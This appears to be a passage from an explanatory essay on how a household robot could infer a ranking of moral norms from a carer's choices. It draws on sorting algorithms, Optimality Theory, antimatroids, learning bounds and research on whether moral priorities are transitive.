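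In the worst case, transitivity never helps. Goswami and Jacob study a carpenter who can compare nuts only with bolts. Similarly, suppose five duties about people and five about property conflict only across the two lists. If the duties about people always win, no two rankings can be chained together, so none of the 25 comparisons can be inferred from the others. Now suppose they always win with one exception, where a property duty outranks a duty about people. The other four duties about people outrank that property duty, which outranks the duty it beats, which outranks the other four property duties. These nine comparisons imply the remaining 16, but the robot might have to go through nearly all 25 to find the exception.

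How hard the search is depends on the pattern of forbidden pairs. According to Kuszmaul and Narayanan, an earlier algorithm by Indranil Banerjee and Dana Richards needs about $(n+q)\log n$ comparisons if there are $q$ forbidden pairs. *Sorting with constraints* (Manas, 2025) gives two algorithms that can need few comparisons even when many pairs are forbidden, depending on how those pairs are arranged. The first divides the elements into $k$ groups with no forbidden pair inside any group and sorts each group in the ordinary way. It then works through every two groups side by side, moving at least one place along one of them with each comparison. This takes on the order of $n \log n + nk$ comparisons. The algorithm then finds the direction of each allowed pair by looking for a chain. The second algorithm needs about $nc \log n$ comparisons, where $c$ is the size of the largest set of elements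 in which every pair is forbidden. Both work without the guaranteed path.

An efficient search can still leave many priorities undetermined. The earlier robot learned ten norms in a home and ten in a hospital. If nobody can stage a conflict between the two lists, $k$ and $c$ are both 2, so either algorithm would finish quickly. But it would return two separate rankings, and every way of merging them would still fit the observations.

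Other bounds depend on the *width* $w$ of the partial order, which is the size of the largest set of elements in which no two are ranked against each other. Goswami and Jacob's algorithm takes at most about $w n^{1.5} \log n$ comparisons, or $n^2$ if that is smaller. *Algorithms for the Generalized Poset Sorting Problem* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) improves this to about $wn + n^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

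Jiang and colleagues also consider comparisons that can have the answer "neither ranks above the other", which a carer with no view on P and T might give. For a program that may ask about any pair, *Sorting and Selection in Posets* (2007) gives an algorithm that finds the partial order with on the order of $n \log n + wn$ questions, which is the best possible. The program can then distinguish a pair that the carer leaves unranked from a pair that nobody asked him about. The robot only watches, so it can't tell which of these a missing arrow represents.

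### If conflicts were random

Suppose the robot observes each pair of norms with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. It identifies the full ranking only if it observes all $n-1$ adjacent pairs, which has probability

$$p^{\,n-1}$$

If the robot observes each pair of norms with probability $p = 0.9$, its chance of identifying the full ranking is 0.39 for ten norms and 0.14 for 20. For a 0.95 chance with 20 norms, $p$ would need to be about 0.997.

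Kuszmaul and Narayanan also study random comparisons, but they assume that every pair adjacent in the order can be compared, so a program can always recover the order. They show that doing so takes only about $n \log(np)$ comparisons on average.

The chance that a particular pair stays open falls with its distance in rank. An adjacent pair stays open with probability $1-p$. If the norms are two ranks apart, the robot must miss the direct conflict and also at least one of the two conflicts that link them through the norm in between. The probability is

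$$(1-p)(1-p^2)$$

which is 0.019 at $p = 0.9$. For larger distances, start at the upper norm and go down the ranking one norm at a time, counting the norms that chains from the upper norm have reached, including the upper norm itself. If the count is $k$, the next norm stays out of reach with probability $(1-p)^k$. Each norm that the chains reach makes the next one easier to reach, so the chance of an open pair drops quickly when $p$ is high:

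| Distance in rank | Chance of staying open, $p = 0.4$ | Chance of staying open, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.29% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.04% |

With ten norms and $p = 0.9$, the robot fails to observe 4.5 pairs on average. Transitivity settles about 3.4 of them, leaving about 1.1 open. On average, 84% of the open pairs are adjacent in the ranking and 98% are at most two ranks apart. With 100 norms, only about 0.24% of pairs would stay open, but the robot would have only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of identifying the full ranking.

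The household robot observed four of its ten pairs, and five remain open. If each pair had been observed with probability 0.4, an average of 5.05 would remain open. At that level of coverage, transitivity settles few of the unobserved pairs.

### Why real conflicts are not random

The conflicts the robot sees depend on the household, and one feature of the household can remove many pairs at once. If nobody in the house has any secrets, the robot will never see P conflict with anything. Suppose it has ten norms and observes every pair that doesn't involve P. It has seen 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%, but P could still go in any of ten places. If P is really at the top or the bottom of the ranking, one of its open pairs is nine ranks apart. The open pairs are close in rank only if the missing conflicts are scattered, so that chains of observed conflicts can bypass them.

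The robot that learned its norms in a home and a hospital has an even larger gap. It observed 90 of its 190 pairs, or 47%, and all 100 pairs across the two lists are open. If it had observed each pair at random with a 47% chance, only about 31 pairs would be open on average.

People's caution can do more damage if it removes the conflicts that transitivity can't replace. If the carer works hardest to avoid conflicts between his two most important norms, the missing pair is adjacent in the ranking. He might also take more care to avoid dilemmas he finds hard to decide, which may often involve norms close in rank. Suppose the robot observes each of the nine adjacent pairs with probability 0.5 and every other pair for certain. It still sees 40.5 of the 45 pairs on average, as many as in the random case with $p = 0.9$, but its chance of identifying the full ranking falls from 39% to about 0.2%.

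The bias could also work in the robot's favour. If every adjacent pair conflicted and all the missing pairs were further apart, the robot could see the same average number of conflicts and always recover the full ranking. So a robot that observes 90% of pairs could have almost any chance of recovering the full ranking. The table of settled and open pairs is a better guide because it depends only on which conflicts the robot saw, not on assumptions about why the others are missing.

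## What if a dilemma involves more than two norms?

In each of the four scenes, only two norms applied to the carer's choice, but many dilemmas involve more. Suppose a letter arrives offering the user's daughter the job abroad. The user sees it in the carer's hand and asks what it is. If the carer tells her, he breaks the daughter's confidence (P). To keep the secret, he would have to call the letter an advertisement and shred it before she can read it, which would violate the norms of telling the truth (T) and not damaging property (D).

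Under lexicographic choice, the highest-ranked of these three norms decides. Leaving the carer's other choices aside for now, there are six possible orders:

| Orders of T, D and P | What the carer does |
|---|---|
| TDP, TPD, DTP, DPT | tells her, violating P |
| PTD, PDT | lies and shreds the letter, violating T and D |

If he lies and shreds the letter, P outranks both T and D, and the robot can draw an arrow for each ranking. If he tells her, the robot learns only that at least one of T and D outranks P. That rules out two of the six orders but doesn't fix the order of any pair. P still ranks above T in DPT and above D in TPD, and either of T and D can outrank the other. The same is true of any three norms when an agent must break either two of them together or the third alone.

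A partial order cannot express this "or". No two norms are ranked the same way in all four fitting orders, so the only partial order that admits all four contains no rankings. It therefore also admits the two orders that the carer's choice ruled out.

### Settling a pair without a chain

The robot can infer more by combining the "or" with the other scenes. If the carer tells the user about the letter, five of the eleven orders remain: HDPTO, HDTPO, HTDPO, HTPDO and HTPOD. H comes first in all of them, so the robot now knows that preventing injury outranks keeping confidences, even though it has never seen those two norms conflict and no chain of arrows joins them. H ranks above both T and D, and at least one of them ranks above P, so H must rank above P. The rule that a pair is settled only if a chain joins its norms therefore holds only when every conflict involves two norms.

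The robot can now tell from the scene about the letter what to do about the grandson on the ladder. If the carer had lied and shredded the letter, six possible orders of the norms would remain. All six would rank P above both T and D, but only three would rank H above P, so the priority between H and P would still be open.

Even after the robot adds H over P to its table, the table doesn't contain everything it has learned. Eight orders fit the settled pairs, but three of them, HPDTO, HPTDO and HPTOD, place P above both T and D. The robot should also record that T or D outranks P, which rules out those three orders and may help it settle another pair. If the robot later sees the carer put P above D, then T must outrank P.

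All this assumes that the carer chooses lexicographically. If he weighs his norms instead, T and D together might outweigh P even though neither would alone. Suppose the weights are 6 for P, 5 for H, and 4 each for T and D, and every violation counts once. The carer would still act as he did in the scenes that showed H over T and H over D. He would also still tell the user about the letter, since 4 + 4 is more than 6, but he would keep the grandson's secret.

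### Constraints in grammar

Linguists have studied this kind of evidence closely because of *Optimality Theory*, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky first presented in 1991. In this theory, a grammar is a ranking of constraints on the form of words. All languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. A word has a stored form and many candidate pronunciations, each of which violates some constraints. Lexicographic choice picks the winning candidate, with constraints in place of norms, and each constraint favours the candidate that violates it less. A linguist inferring the ranking from the winning pronunciations is in the same position as the robot.

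*Ranking and Necessity* (Brasoveanu and Prince 2005) gives an example from Lardil, an Australian language. The Lardil word for a dugong is *kentapal*, in which two syllables end in a consonant. One constraint forbids such syllables and so favours the alternative *kenatapa*, which has none. Three other constraints favour the actual word: one against inserting vowels, one against deleting sounds, and one that keeps the last sound of a word at its end. At least one of these three must outrank the constraint against syllable-final consonants, but the comparison does not show which.

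An *elementary ranking condition* states exactly what such a comparison shows. Take the option that won and one option that lost. Mark each norm W if it favours the winner, L if it favours the loser, and e if the two options are equal on it. The condition is that some norm with a W outranks every norm with an L:

$$\exists x \in W \;\; \forall y \in L : \; x > y$$

Each losing option gives its own condition. A conflict between two norms gives one W and one L, which is an ordinary ranking. A condition with one W and several L's is a list of ordinary rankings. A condition contains an "or" only when it has two or more W's.

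An order fits a single condition if the highest of the marked norms has a W, so with $w$ W's and $l$ L's the share of all orders that fit is $w/(w+l)$. For *kentapal* this is three quarters. Adding norms to the winning side raises the share, so the choice rules out fewer orders.

Conditions can also be combined. Riggle (2009), in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, describes an operation called *fusion*, which Prince devised. The fused condition has an L for any norm with an L in at least one of the original conditions, an e for any norm with an e in all of them, and a W for the rest. Applied to three of the robot's observations, it gives:

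| | H | T | P | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H over T | W | L | e | e | e |
| H over D | W | e | e | e | L |
| T or D over P | e | W | L | e | W |
| **Fusion** | **W** | **L** | **L** | e | **L** |

The last row shows that H outranks T, P and D, so the program has found H over P without considering the two cases separately. Fusion works because the highest-ranked norm marked W or L in any of the original rows cannot have an L, since in each row some norm marked W outranks every norm marked L. The highest-ranked norm must therefore have a W in the fused row. Any condition that follows from a set of conditions also follows from fusing some subset of them.

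If a fused row has L's but no W's, no order of the norms satisfies all the conditions. This can happen even when any two of the conditions are compatible. Suppose three choices show that B or C outranks A, that A or C outranks B, and that A or B outranks C. Each choice rules out a different norm as the highest of the three, so none of them can be highest.

### What an antimatroid is

The robot can build an order from the top down, one norm at a time. At each step, a norm is available if the robot can place it next without contradicting what it has observed. With a partial order, a norm becomes available once *all* the norms above it are in place. But after the carer tells the user about the letter, P becomes available once *either* T or D is in place.

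An *antimatroid* describes any process of this kind that meets two requirements, stated here in Berendsohn's (2025) informal terms. Once an item is available, it stays available until someone chooses it. Whether an item is available depends only on which items were chosen before it, not on their order. Given only the letter, T and D are available from the start, and P becomes available once either has been chosen. This produces exactly four orders, TDP, DTP, TPD and DPT. Berendsohn uses the same pattern to show that antimatroids are more general than partial orders. The set contains both TPD and its reverse, DPT. No item comes before another in both, so a partial order that allows both can't rank any pair and must allow all six orders.

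Merchant and Riggle (2012), in *Erc Sets and Antimatroids*, prove that antimatroids and consistent sets of ranking conditions are the same thing in two forms. (A set is consistent if at least one order fits it.) They define an antimatroid through the groups of norms that could fill the top places. In the letter example, every group of T, D and P is possible except P by itself. Such a family of groups is an antimatroid if it has these properties:

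- Starting from any possible group, you can remove norms one at a time until none are left, or add them one at a time until all are included, and every group along the way is possible.
- Merging two possible groups gives another possible group.

Ranking conditions guarantee the merging property. If a possible group contains a norm with an L, it must also contain one of the norms with a W that could outrank it. Merging two possible groups removes no norms, so the merged group still contains a W for each L. For a partial order, the overlap of two possible groups is also always possible. That isn't true here, because T and P can fill the top two places and so can D and P, but their overlap is P alone, which is not a possible group.

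To translate an antimatroid back into conditions, one finds the smallest groups of norms in which some norm can never come first. In the letter example, the only such group is all three norms, in which P can never come first, because any two of them can appear in either order. Each such group gives the condition that at least one of its other norms outranks the one that cannot come first. Merchant and Riggle show that translating in either direction and back again loses nothing.

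The result also limits what a robot can learn from lexicographic choices. Berendsohn notes that any antimatroid containing an order of three items and its reverse must also contain other orders. So if HTP and PTH both fit the observations, HPT fits them too. No series of choices could narrow the carer's possible rankings to just two opposite ones.

An "or" doesn't make the ranking much harder to complete if the robot can ask questions. Berendsohn shows that the number of pairwise comparisons needed is on the order of the logarithm of the number of fitting orders, as it is for partial orders. The robot compares the available norms, places the highest, and checks which others have become available. In the five orders that remain after the letter, H goes first. The robot then asks about T and D. If the carer puts T higher, P becomes available and the robot asks about P and D. If he puts P higher,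 O becomes available, and a question about D and O completes the order. Three questions are always enough here, but two can't distinguish five orders.

### Two ways to resolve the "or"

A learner may arrive at a definite ranking by choosing which norm was responsible. *The Irreducible Uncertainty of Ranking and Ordering*, a 2021 abstract, shows how much can depend on this choice. In one hypothetical language, people pronounce the word *pat* in full. The alternative *pa* would avoid a final consonant, but it would violate both a constraint against deleting consonants and one that protects the last sound of a word. So at least one of these two outranks the constraint against syllables that end in a consonant.

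Two learners who both pronounce *pat* correctly can differ on a longer word, *patka*. Dropping the *t* from *patka* would still delete a consonant, but the last sound of the word would survive. A learner who attributes the *t* in *pat* to the rule against deletion ranks that rule above the ban on syllable-final consonants, and so keeps the *t* in *patka*. A learner who ranks the rule protecting last sounds first, the ban second and the rule against deletion third says *paka*. Nothing either learner has heard shows which ranking is right.

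The robot could make the same mistake after the letter. Suppose the user's son later asks whether his sister is moving abroad, and refusing to answer would reveal that she is. No letter or other property is at stake, so the dilemma is between T and P. The robot tells him if it credited T for the carer's choice, but lies if it credited D and ranked T below P. T ranks above P in four of the five remaining orders, but the carer's order may be the fifth, HDPTO.

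Seeing more letters would not help the robot separate T from D as long as the two appear only together against P. The same abstract describes a similar case, an invented language in which vowels are long exactly when they are stressed. A certain vowel changes its sound when it is long and stressed, and no word can show whether length or stress causes the change.

Ranking T and D as a tied group above P implies that both outrank P, so it wrongly excludes TPD and DPT, which also fit the carer's choice. According to Yanovich's *On sets of OT rankings* (2011), any method that returns a single ranking with tied groups implies more than an "or" supports. One such method, Recursive Constraint Demotion, has long been standard in the field. Brasoveanu and Prince point out that four different states of knowledge can lie behind the same tied ranking: both norms must outrank P (two possible orders),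 at least one must (four), T must while D can go anywhere (three), or D must while T can go anywhere (three).

Yanovich instead stores several partial orders at once. Two are enough for the robot, one that adds T over P to its earlier observations and one that adds D over P. An order fits if it extends at least one of them. In one of his examples, three observations show that A or B outranks E, that A or C outranks E, and that C or D outranks E. Sixty of the 120 possible orders fit, and he describes them all with three partial orders. The observations rule out half the orders without settling any pair, so counting settled pairs can badly understate what a system has learned.

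### How many examples are enough?

Riggle shows that a learner doesn't need an enormous number of examples, even though the number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of norms. The argument uses the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, a standard measure of how flexible a set of hypotheses is. The conflicts in a list are fully independent of one another if every combination of their outcomes fits some total order. The dimension is the size of the largest such list.

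For $k$ norms the dimension is $k-1$. It is at least this high because, if the norms are placed in a row, there are $k-1$ conflicts between neighbours, and every combination of outcomes fits some order, since the outcomes can't form a ring. It is no higher because any $k$ conflicts between pairs must include a ring, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, and no order fits outcomes that go around the ring.

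Riggle's proof also covers conflicts among three or more norms. He shows that it is always possible to remove one conflict and one norm from a fully independent list of conflicts and leave a list that is still fully independent. If $k$ independent conflicts were possible among $k$ norms, repeating this step would lead to two independent conflicts between two norms. This is impossible because two independent conflicts have four combinations of outcomes, while two norms can be ordered in only two ways.

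Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved in 1989 that a learner with dimension $d$ needs at most this many examples:

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\left(d \ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right) \right\rceil$$

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that any order that fits them will mispredict less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future conflicts. For 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula gives 914 examples for five norms and 3,787 for 20. The number of examples grows about as fast as the number of norms, while the number of possible orders grows from 120 to more than $10^{18}$.

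For lists this short, counting the orders gives much smaller figures. An order that mispredicts more than 10% of conflicts has less than a $0.9^m$ chance of matching $m$ independent examples. The chance that any such order among the 120 matches all $m$ examples is therefore below $120 \times 0.9^m$, which is under 5% once $m$ reaches 74. For 20 norms, the same calculation gives 431 examples.

Both calculations assume that future conflicts come from the same source as the examples, with the same frequencies. If H and P never conflict in the household, a robot that ranks them the wrong way round loses no accuracy there, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that it ranks them correctly. Riggle notes that the bound covers even learners that "err maximally on all unobserved data". The bound doesn't rule out errors on rare conflicts either. If one conflict in twenty were between H and P, the robot could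 get all of those wrong and still be 95% accurate.

A different kind of guarantee does extend to new kinds of conflict, provided that the robot learns the right answer after each one. In *Sampling Rankings* (Riggle, 2010), the learner counts the orders that still fit the answers so far and chooses whatever most of them favour. With $k$ norms, it makes fewer than $k \log_2 k$ mistakes, which is at most 33 for ten norms, whatever conflicts arise and in whatever sequence. With two options, the bound follows in the same way as the limit on wrong predictions in sorting. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their seriousness, and the robot may make one the first time it meets a new kind of conflict.

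No learner that starts without observations can guarantee fewer than $k-1$ mistakes. Its first conflicts might be the $k-1$ between neighbours in the row, and however it decided them, some priority order would make every decision wrong. With the household robot's five norms, that would be four mistakes.

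## Are priorities among norms transitive?

The robot has never seen preventing injury (H) conflict with obeying the user (O). It ranks H above O only because the carer put H above telling the truth (T) and T above O. If the carer's priorities can be circular, this ranking may be wrong even though the robot understood every scene correctly.

Transitivity is a strong assumption. Seven norms make 21 pairs, and someone could decide them in about 2.1 million ways. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, note that only 5,040 of these patterns, or 0.24%, are transitive. A person who decided each pair independently would almost certainly create a cycle.

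### Reasons to expect transitive priorities

Circular priorities give no guidance when all the norms in the circle conflict at once. Suppose someone ranks T above keeping confidences (P), P above O, and O above T, and has to violate exactly one of them. Whichever he violates, he would rather have violated another: P rather than T, O rather than P, and T rather than O. Someone with a transitive ranking can always violate the lowest-ranked norm.

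Someone with circular priorities can also lose money. Wasson and colleagues trace this *money-pump* argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. For example, a man has made promises to Ann, Ben and Carl and can keep only two of them. He thinks it worse to let down Ann than Ben, worse to let down Ben than Carl, and worse to let down Carl than Ann. He is about to let down Ann, so he pays a little to let down Ben instead. He then pays to switch from Ben to Carl, and again to switch from Carl to Ann, so after three payments he is still going to let down Ann.

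He could escape by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. Even if the argument works, it only gives people a reason to avoid circular priorities, and the robot needs to know whether they actually do.

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, tested this with 28 people. They used seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and care for people's physical well-being. Participants compared short scenes in pairs, with each scene describing a violation of one principle. People don't always give the same answer to the same comparison, so the researchers tested three explanations of the variation:

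- Each person has one transitive ranking and follows it at least half the time on every pair.
- Each person has one transitive ranking and rarely departs from it.
- Each person has several transitive rankings and draws on different ones at different times.

Every participant's choices were consistent with the first and third explanations. The second did poorly, and a statistical comparison favoured the third. Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

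This supports transitivity, but it is less encouraging for a robot that sees each conflict once and assumes a single fixed ranking. The sample was small, and participants judged other people's conduct, so their judgments may not match what they would do themselves. Huang (2024), in *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference*, also concludes that people's moral preferences are largely transitive, but Regenwetter supervised this dissertation, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

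*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger study that used a different method. The researchers asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would end the war sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, then judged them all again after a change in who supported the war. The researchers looked for contradictions, including those that appear only when several choices are considered together. Someone answering at random would typically produce 61 contradictions in 21 answers. Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version of the story, produced none. This shows that most participants traded off two values, civilians' lives and soldiers' lives, consistently,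 but the study did not test whether people can place many norms in one ranking.

### How far a chain can be trusted

Suppose the third explanation is right, and a person draws on several transitive rankings. In any ranking that fails to place $x$ above $z$, either $x$ is not above $y$ or $y$ is not above $z$. It follows that

$$\Pr[x > z] \ge \Pr[x > y] + \Pr[y > z] - 1$$

If the carer puts H above T 90% of the time and T above O 90% of the time, he must put H above O at least 80% of the time. If each figure is only 60%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 20%, so he might usually put O above H. The minimum also falls as the chain gets longer, and five links of 90% guarantee only 50%. The robot saw each of its four conflicts once, so it can't tell whether the carer follows a given priority 90% of the time or 60%.

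A learner that observes a circle may be seeing a real one or the result of an error. The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues that people's intuitions are mostly transitive, so error is the best explanation for any particular exception. Whether that follows depends on how rare real circles are. If each comparison has a 10% chance of error, someone with a transitive ranking of three norms will appear to have a circle 9% of the time, while someone with a real circle will appear to have one 73% of the time. Error is therefore the more likely explanation only if fewer than about one in nine sets of three norms are really circular.

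Repeated observations make the robot less likely to mistake a transitive person's priorities for circular ones. If it saw each of the three conflicts three times and went by the majority, it would make this mistake less than 3% of the time.

### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose that three carers work shifts in another house, and that each has a transitive ranking:

| Carer | Ranking |
|---|---|
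| Morning | T, P, O |
| Afternoon | P, O, T |
| Night | O, T, P |

Two of the three carers put T above P, two put P above O, and two put O above T. This is the majority cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If a robot pooled their choices and never saw T conflict with O, it would infer from the other two majorities that T outranks O, and two of the three carers would disagree.

If the three carers' rankings were random and independent, 15% of chains of two majorities would lead to a conclusion that most of the carers reject. The inequality above also applies to shares of people, so if at least 75% of carers agree on each of two links, at least half must agree with the conclusion. If everyone agrees on both links, everyone agrees with the conclusion too.

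When people sometimes vary their choices, averaging the preferences of just two people can produce a circle. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one chooser prefers $x$ to $y$ 90% of the time, $y$ to $z$ 60% and $x$ to $z$ 90%. The other's figures are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each usually follows a transitive ranking, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so overall $x$ is preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Averaging can also create a consistent ranking that fits none of the original data, as Wasson and colleagues found with language models.

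The natural reply is that nobody in this house has circular priorities, so the robot should keep a separate table for each carer. It could then chain priorities within each table, inferring T above O from T above P and P above O, but it would have less evidence for each table. If it saw the morning carer put T above P and the afternoon carer put P above O, it would have no chain for either carer. If its log doesn't record who was on duty, it can't make separate tables. The problem is probably common, since Regenwetter and colleagues found extreme differences between individuals.

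### Small violations and changing circumstances

Even one person's choices can appear circular if the robot ignores how serious each violation is. Suppose a carer weighs his norms and gives these scores to four possible violations:

| Violation | Norm | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a drunk man drive | H | 10 |
| Telling a lie | T | 3 |
| Disobeying the user | O | 2 |
| Letting the user risk a slight scald | H | 1 |

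A robot lies to stop a drunk man from driving, disobeys an order to lie, and lets a user carry her own tea when she insists, despite the risk of a scald. These choices seem to put preventing harm above truthfulness, truthfulness above obedience, and obedience above preventing harm, which is a cycle. The four violations can still be ranked consistently, with a fatal accident as the worst, followed by lying, disobedience and a slight scald. The cycle appears only because the robot gave the fatal accident and the scald the same label.

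The robot can fix this by ranking violations of a particular size, but with three sizes for each of its five norms, it then has 15 items to rank and 90 pairs from different norms to learn, instead of the original ten. It can assume that a larger violation of a norm is worse than a smaller one, which makes some observations very informative. If the carer told a serious lie to prevent a slight scald, that would settle all nine pairs between H and T. If he told a small lie to prevent a death, that would settle only one, so the robot may learn the least about a general priority from the most dramatic conflicts.

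The size of a violation matters more for some norms than for others. Rottman and Young (2019) asked 426 adults to judge harmful acts and impure acts in smaller and larger doses, using the same words, such as "occasionally" and "regularly", for both. A larger dose made harm seem considerably worse but had much less effect on judgments of impurity. Someone could therefore think a large harm is worse than a large impurity but a small harm is less bad than a small impurity. A robot that had seen only the large cases would rank the small ones in the wrong order.

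Circumstances can change a priority even when the size of the stakes stays the same. Guzmán and colleagues estimated the weight participants gave to civilians' lives, on a scale where 0.5 means the same weight as soldiers' lives. The weight was 0.61 when the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. It fell to 0.49 if the civilians supported the war, and rose to 0.80 if the soldiers were volunteers. These shifts made moral sense, and most people were consistent within each version. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the mind constructs a new ranking for each situation and discards it afterwards. If so, transitivity could easily fail when a chain combines choices from two situations.

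A defender of transitivity can explain away an apparent cycle of priorities by including the circumstances in the norm, so that "do not kill civilians who opposed the war" and "do not kill civilians who supported it" are separate norms. But this method can make any set of choices consistent with transitivity. If every situation has its own norms, priorities never form a cycle, but we also can't infer from A outranking B and B outranking C that A outranks C, because B is never the same norm in both comparisons. The defender needs an independent reason to think that a difference in circumstances matters.

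*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants in which the action people judged more moral could depend on how researchers asked. That difference clearly shouldn't matter. A robot that takes one link from a questionnaire and another from observed behaviour may therefore build a chain of priorities that neither source supports. It would be safer to rely on chains whose links come from the same kind of evidence and similar situations.

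### Norms with no ranking between them

A carer may have no ranking of P and H to discover. Ross, who objected to fixed priorities, held that duties such as keeping promises are *prima facie*, meaning that each counts for or against an act but none settles by itself whether the act is right. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He took it as a sign of incommensurability if a third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not better than the other.

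Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a similar pattern in her *small-improvement argument*. Suppose neither a career in banking nor one in interior design seems better overall. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make banking better. If it doesn't, the careers were not equal.

Chang thinks such options can still be comparable. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she describes *parity* as a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equally good. She thinks comparability matters because there may be no justified way to choose between incomparable options.

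Chang's *chaining argument* for comparability starts with Mozart, who was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad sculptor. It then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang holds that no such small improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap, because "comparable" may be vague. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that comparability can be vague only if at least one of the particular relations, such as "better than", is vague.

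Chang concedes that most philosophers writing on these cases favour vagueness. Her main argument against them is that people can settle a vague case by decree, but not one of these. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, but declaring that banking is the better career does not settle which career is better. By the same reasoning, an engineer who programs a robot to put H above P has determined what it will do, but not which norm matters more.

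None of this makes priorities circular. If the carer ranks H above T and T above O, he can still rank H above O, whatever he thinks about P. But the robot can contradict his ranking if it treats "unranked" as "tied". Suppose he ranks H above T but has no ranking of P against either. If P were tied with both, H and T would be tied with each other.

Forced choices can make the carer's priorities look circular. He has to act even when he has no ranking, so he might protect a secret at the risk of an injury one day and reveal a secret to avoid a lie on another. The robot would record P over H and T over P, which form a circle with H over T, the only priority he really holds. The best defence of transitivity here is that it applies to his priorities and not to every choice he makes, but the robot can observe only his choices.

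Gaps can leave someone worse off in the same way circles can. Someone could leave a well-paid banking job for interior design, then leave design for a banking job that pays slightly less than the first. If design is on a par with both banking jobs, each move is permissible, but he ends up worse off than he began. Chang accepts this result because she thinks hard cases allow people to change direction even at a loss. So anyone who uses the money-pump argument against gaps has to show that this loss is irrational, not just that it occurs.

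### Unknown or unranked?

The carer's observed choices fit either order of H and P, or no ranking of the two at all. Observing him in other conflicts can't show whether he ranks them. The lack of an observed conflict between H and P is at most slight evidence that he doesn't, if he tends to avoid dilemmas he can't decide.

Jiang and Nicholls, whose model of the bishops' hierarchy allows for real gaps, give the example of a university department. The head is at the top and a student is at the bottom. Between them are a deputy head, who manages a lecturer, and an administrator, who neither manages nor answers to the deputy head or the lecturer.

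If these people always queue in an order that respects the hierarchy, the administrator can stand ahead of the deputy, between the deputy and the lecturer, or behind the lecturer. If the ranking were complete, with the administrator above the deputy, only the first queue would be possible, so seeing it ten times in a row would be certain. If the administrator had no rank relative to the other two, and the three queues were equally likely, the chance of seeing the first queue ten times in a row would be 1 in 59,049. Without errors, a single queue in one of the other orders would rule out the complete ranking.

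An uneven split doesn't prove that one person ranks above another. The administrator stands ahead of the lecturer in two of the three queues, although neither outranks the other. On the real records of the bishops, Jiang and Nicholls's model, which allows gaps in a ranking, did better than well-known models that allow only complete rankings.

The robot's split of 8 to 3 between H over P and P over H can likewise be read in two ways. If the carer has a fixed ranking, and all 11 fitting orders are equally likely, there is an 8/11 chance that he always puts H first. Alternatively, he may have only the rankings the robot knows, and follow one of the 11 orders at random in each dilemma. He would then put H first in about 8 of every 11 conflicts between H and P.

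The first such conflict can't distinguish these possibilities, because both give H an 8/11 chance of coming first, but repeated conflicts can. If the carer has a fixed ranking and makes no errors, five conflicts would all go the same way. If he has no fixed ranking, the chance of that is only about 20%. Errors make a ranking much harder to detect. If the carer ranks H first but departs from his ranking 10% of the time, the robot would need to see about 33 conflicts, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that he has a ranking. It is unlikely to see that many in a household that has gone several months without one.

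Well-chosen questions could be quicker. An engineer could describe a secret and an injury that the carer has trouble choosing between, then make the injury slightly worse. If the two were evenly balanced, the change should settle his choice. If he remains just as torn, that suggests a real gap in his priorities. She could also let him answer "neither comes first" or "I don't know", since a person can have a priority that he has not yet worked out.

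## How do learning methods rank norms they never saw compared?

The robot's table lists H and P as open, but many methods that learn priorities never build such a table. They return a complete ranking, or a number for each norm that amounts to one. If the robot told the grandmother about the epilepsy tablets because such a ranking put H above P, this would be *silent extrapolation*, which means acting on a ranking of an open pair as if the data had supported it. In practice, the order of H and P can come from how an engineer spelled the norms' names or from how often the same scene happened to recur.

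### Sorting

Topological sorting, the standard way to turn a partial order into a list, builds the list from the top by repeatedly picking a norm that no remaining norm outranks. When several norms qualify, the observations don't determine which comes next, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule.

Suppose it always picks the available norm that comes first alphabetically. H and P are available at first, so it picks H. That makes D and T available too, so it picks D, P and T in turn, and finally O, which gives HDPTO. Reverse alphabetical order gives PHTOD. Both lists fit all four scenes, but they disagree on every open pair except P and T. A robot using the first list would tell the grandmother, while one using the second would keep the secret.

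Even rewording a norm can reverse a priority. If the engineer had called D "respect property" and labelled it R, alphabetical order would give the ranking HPRTO. Keeping confidences would then rank above protecting property instead of below it.

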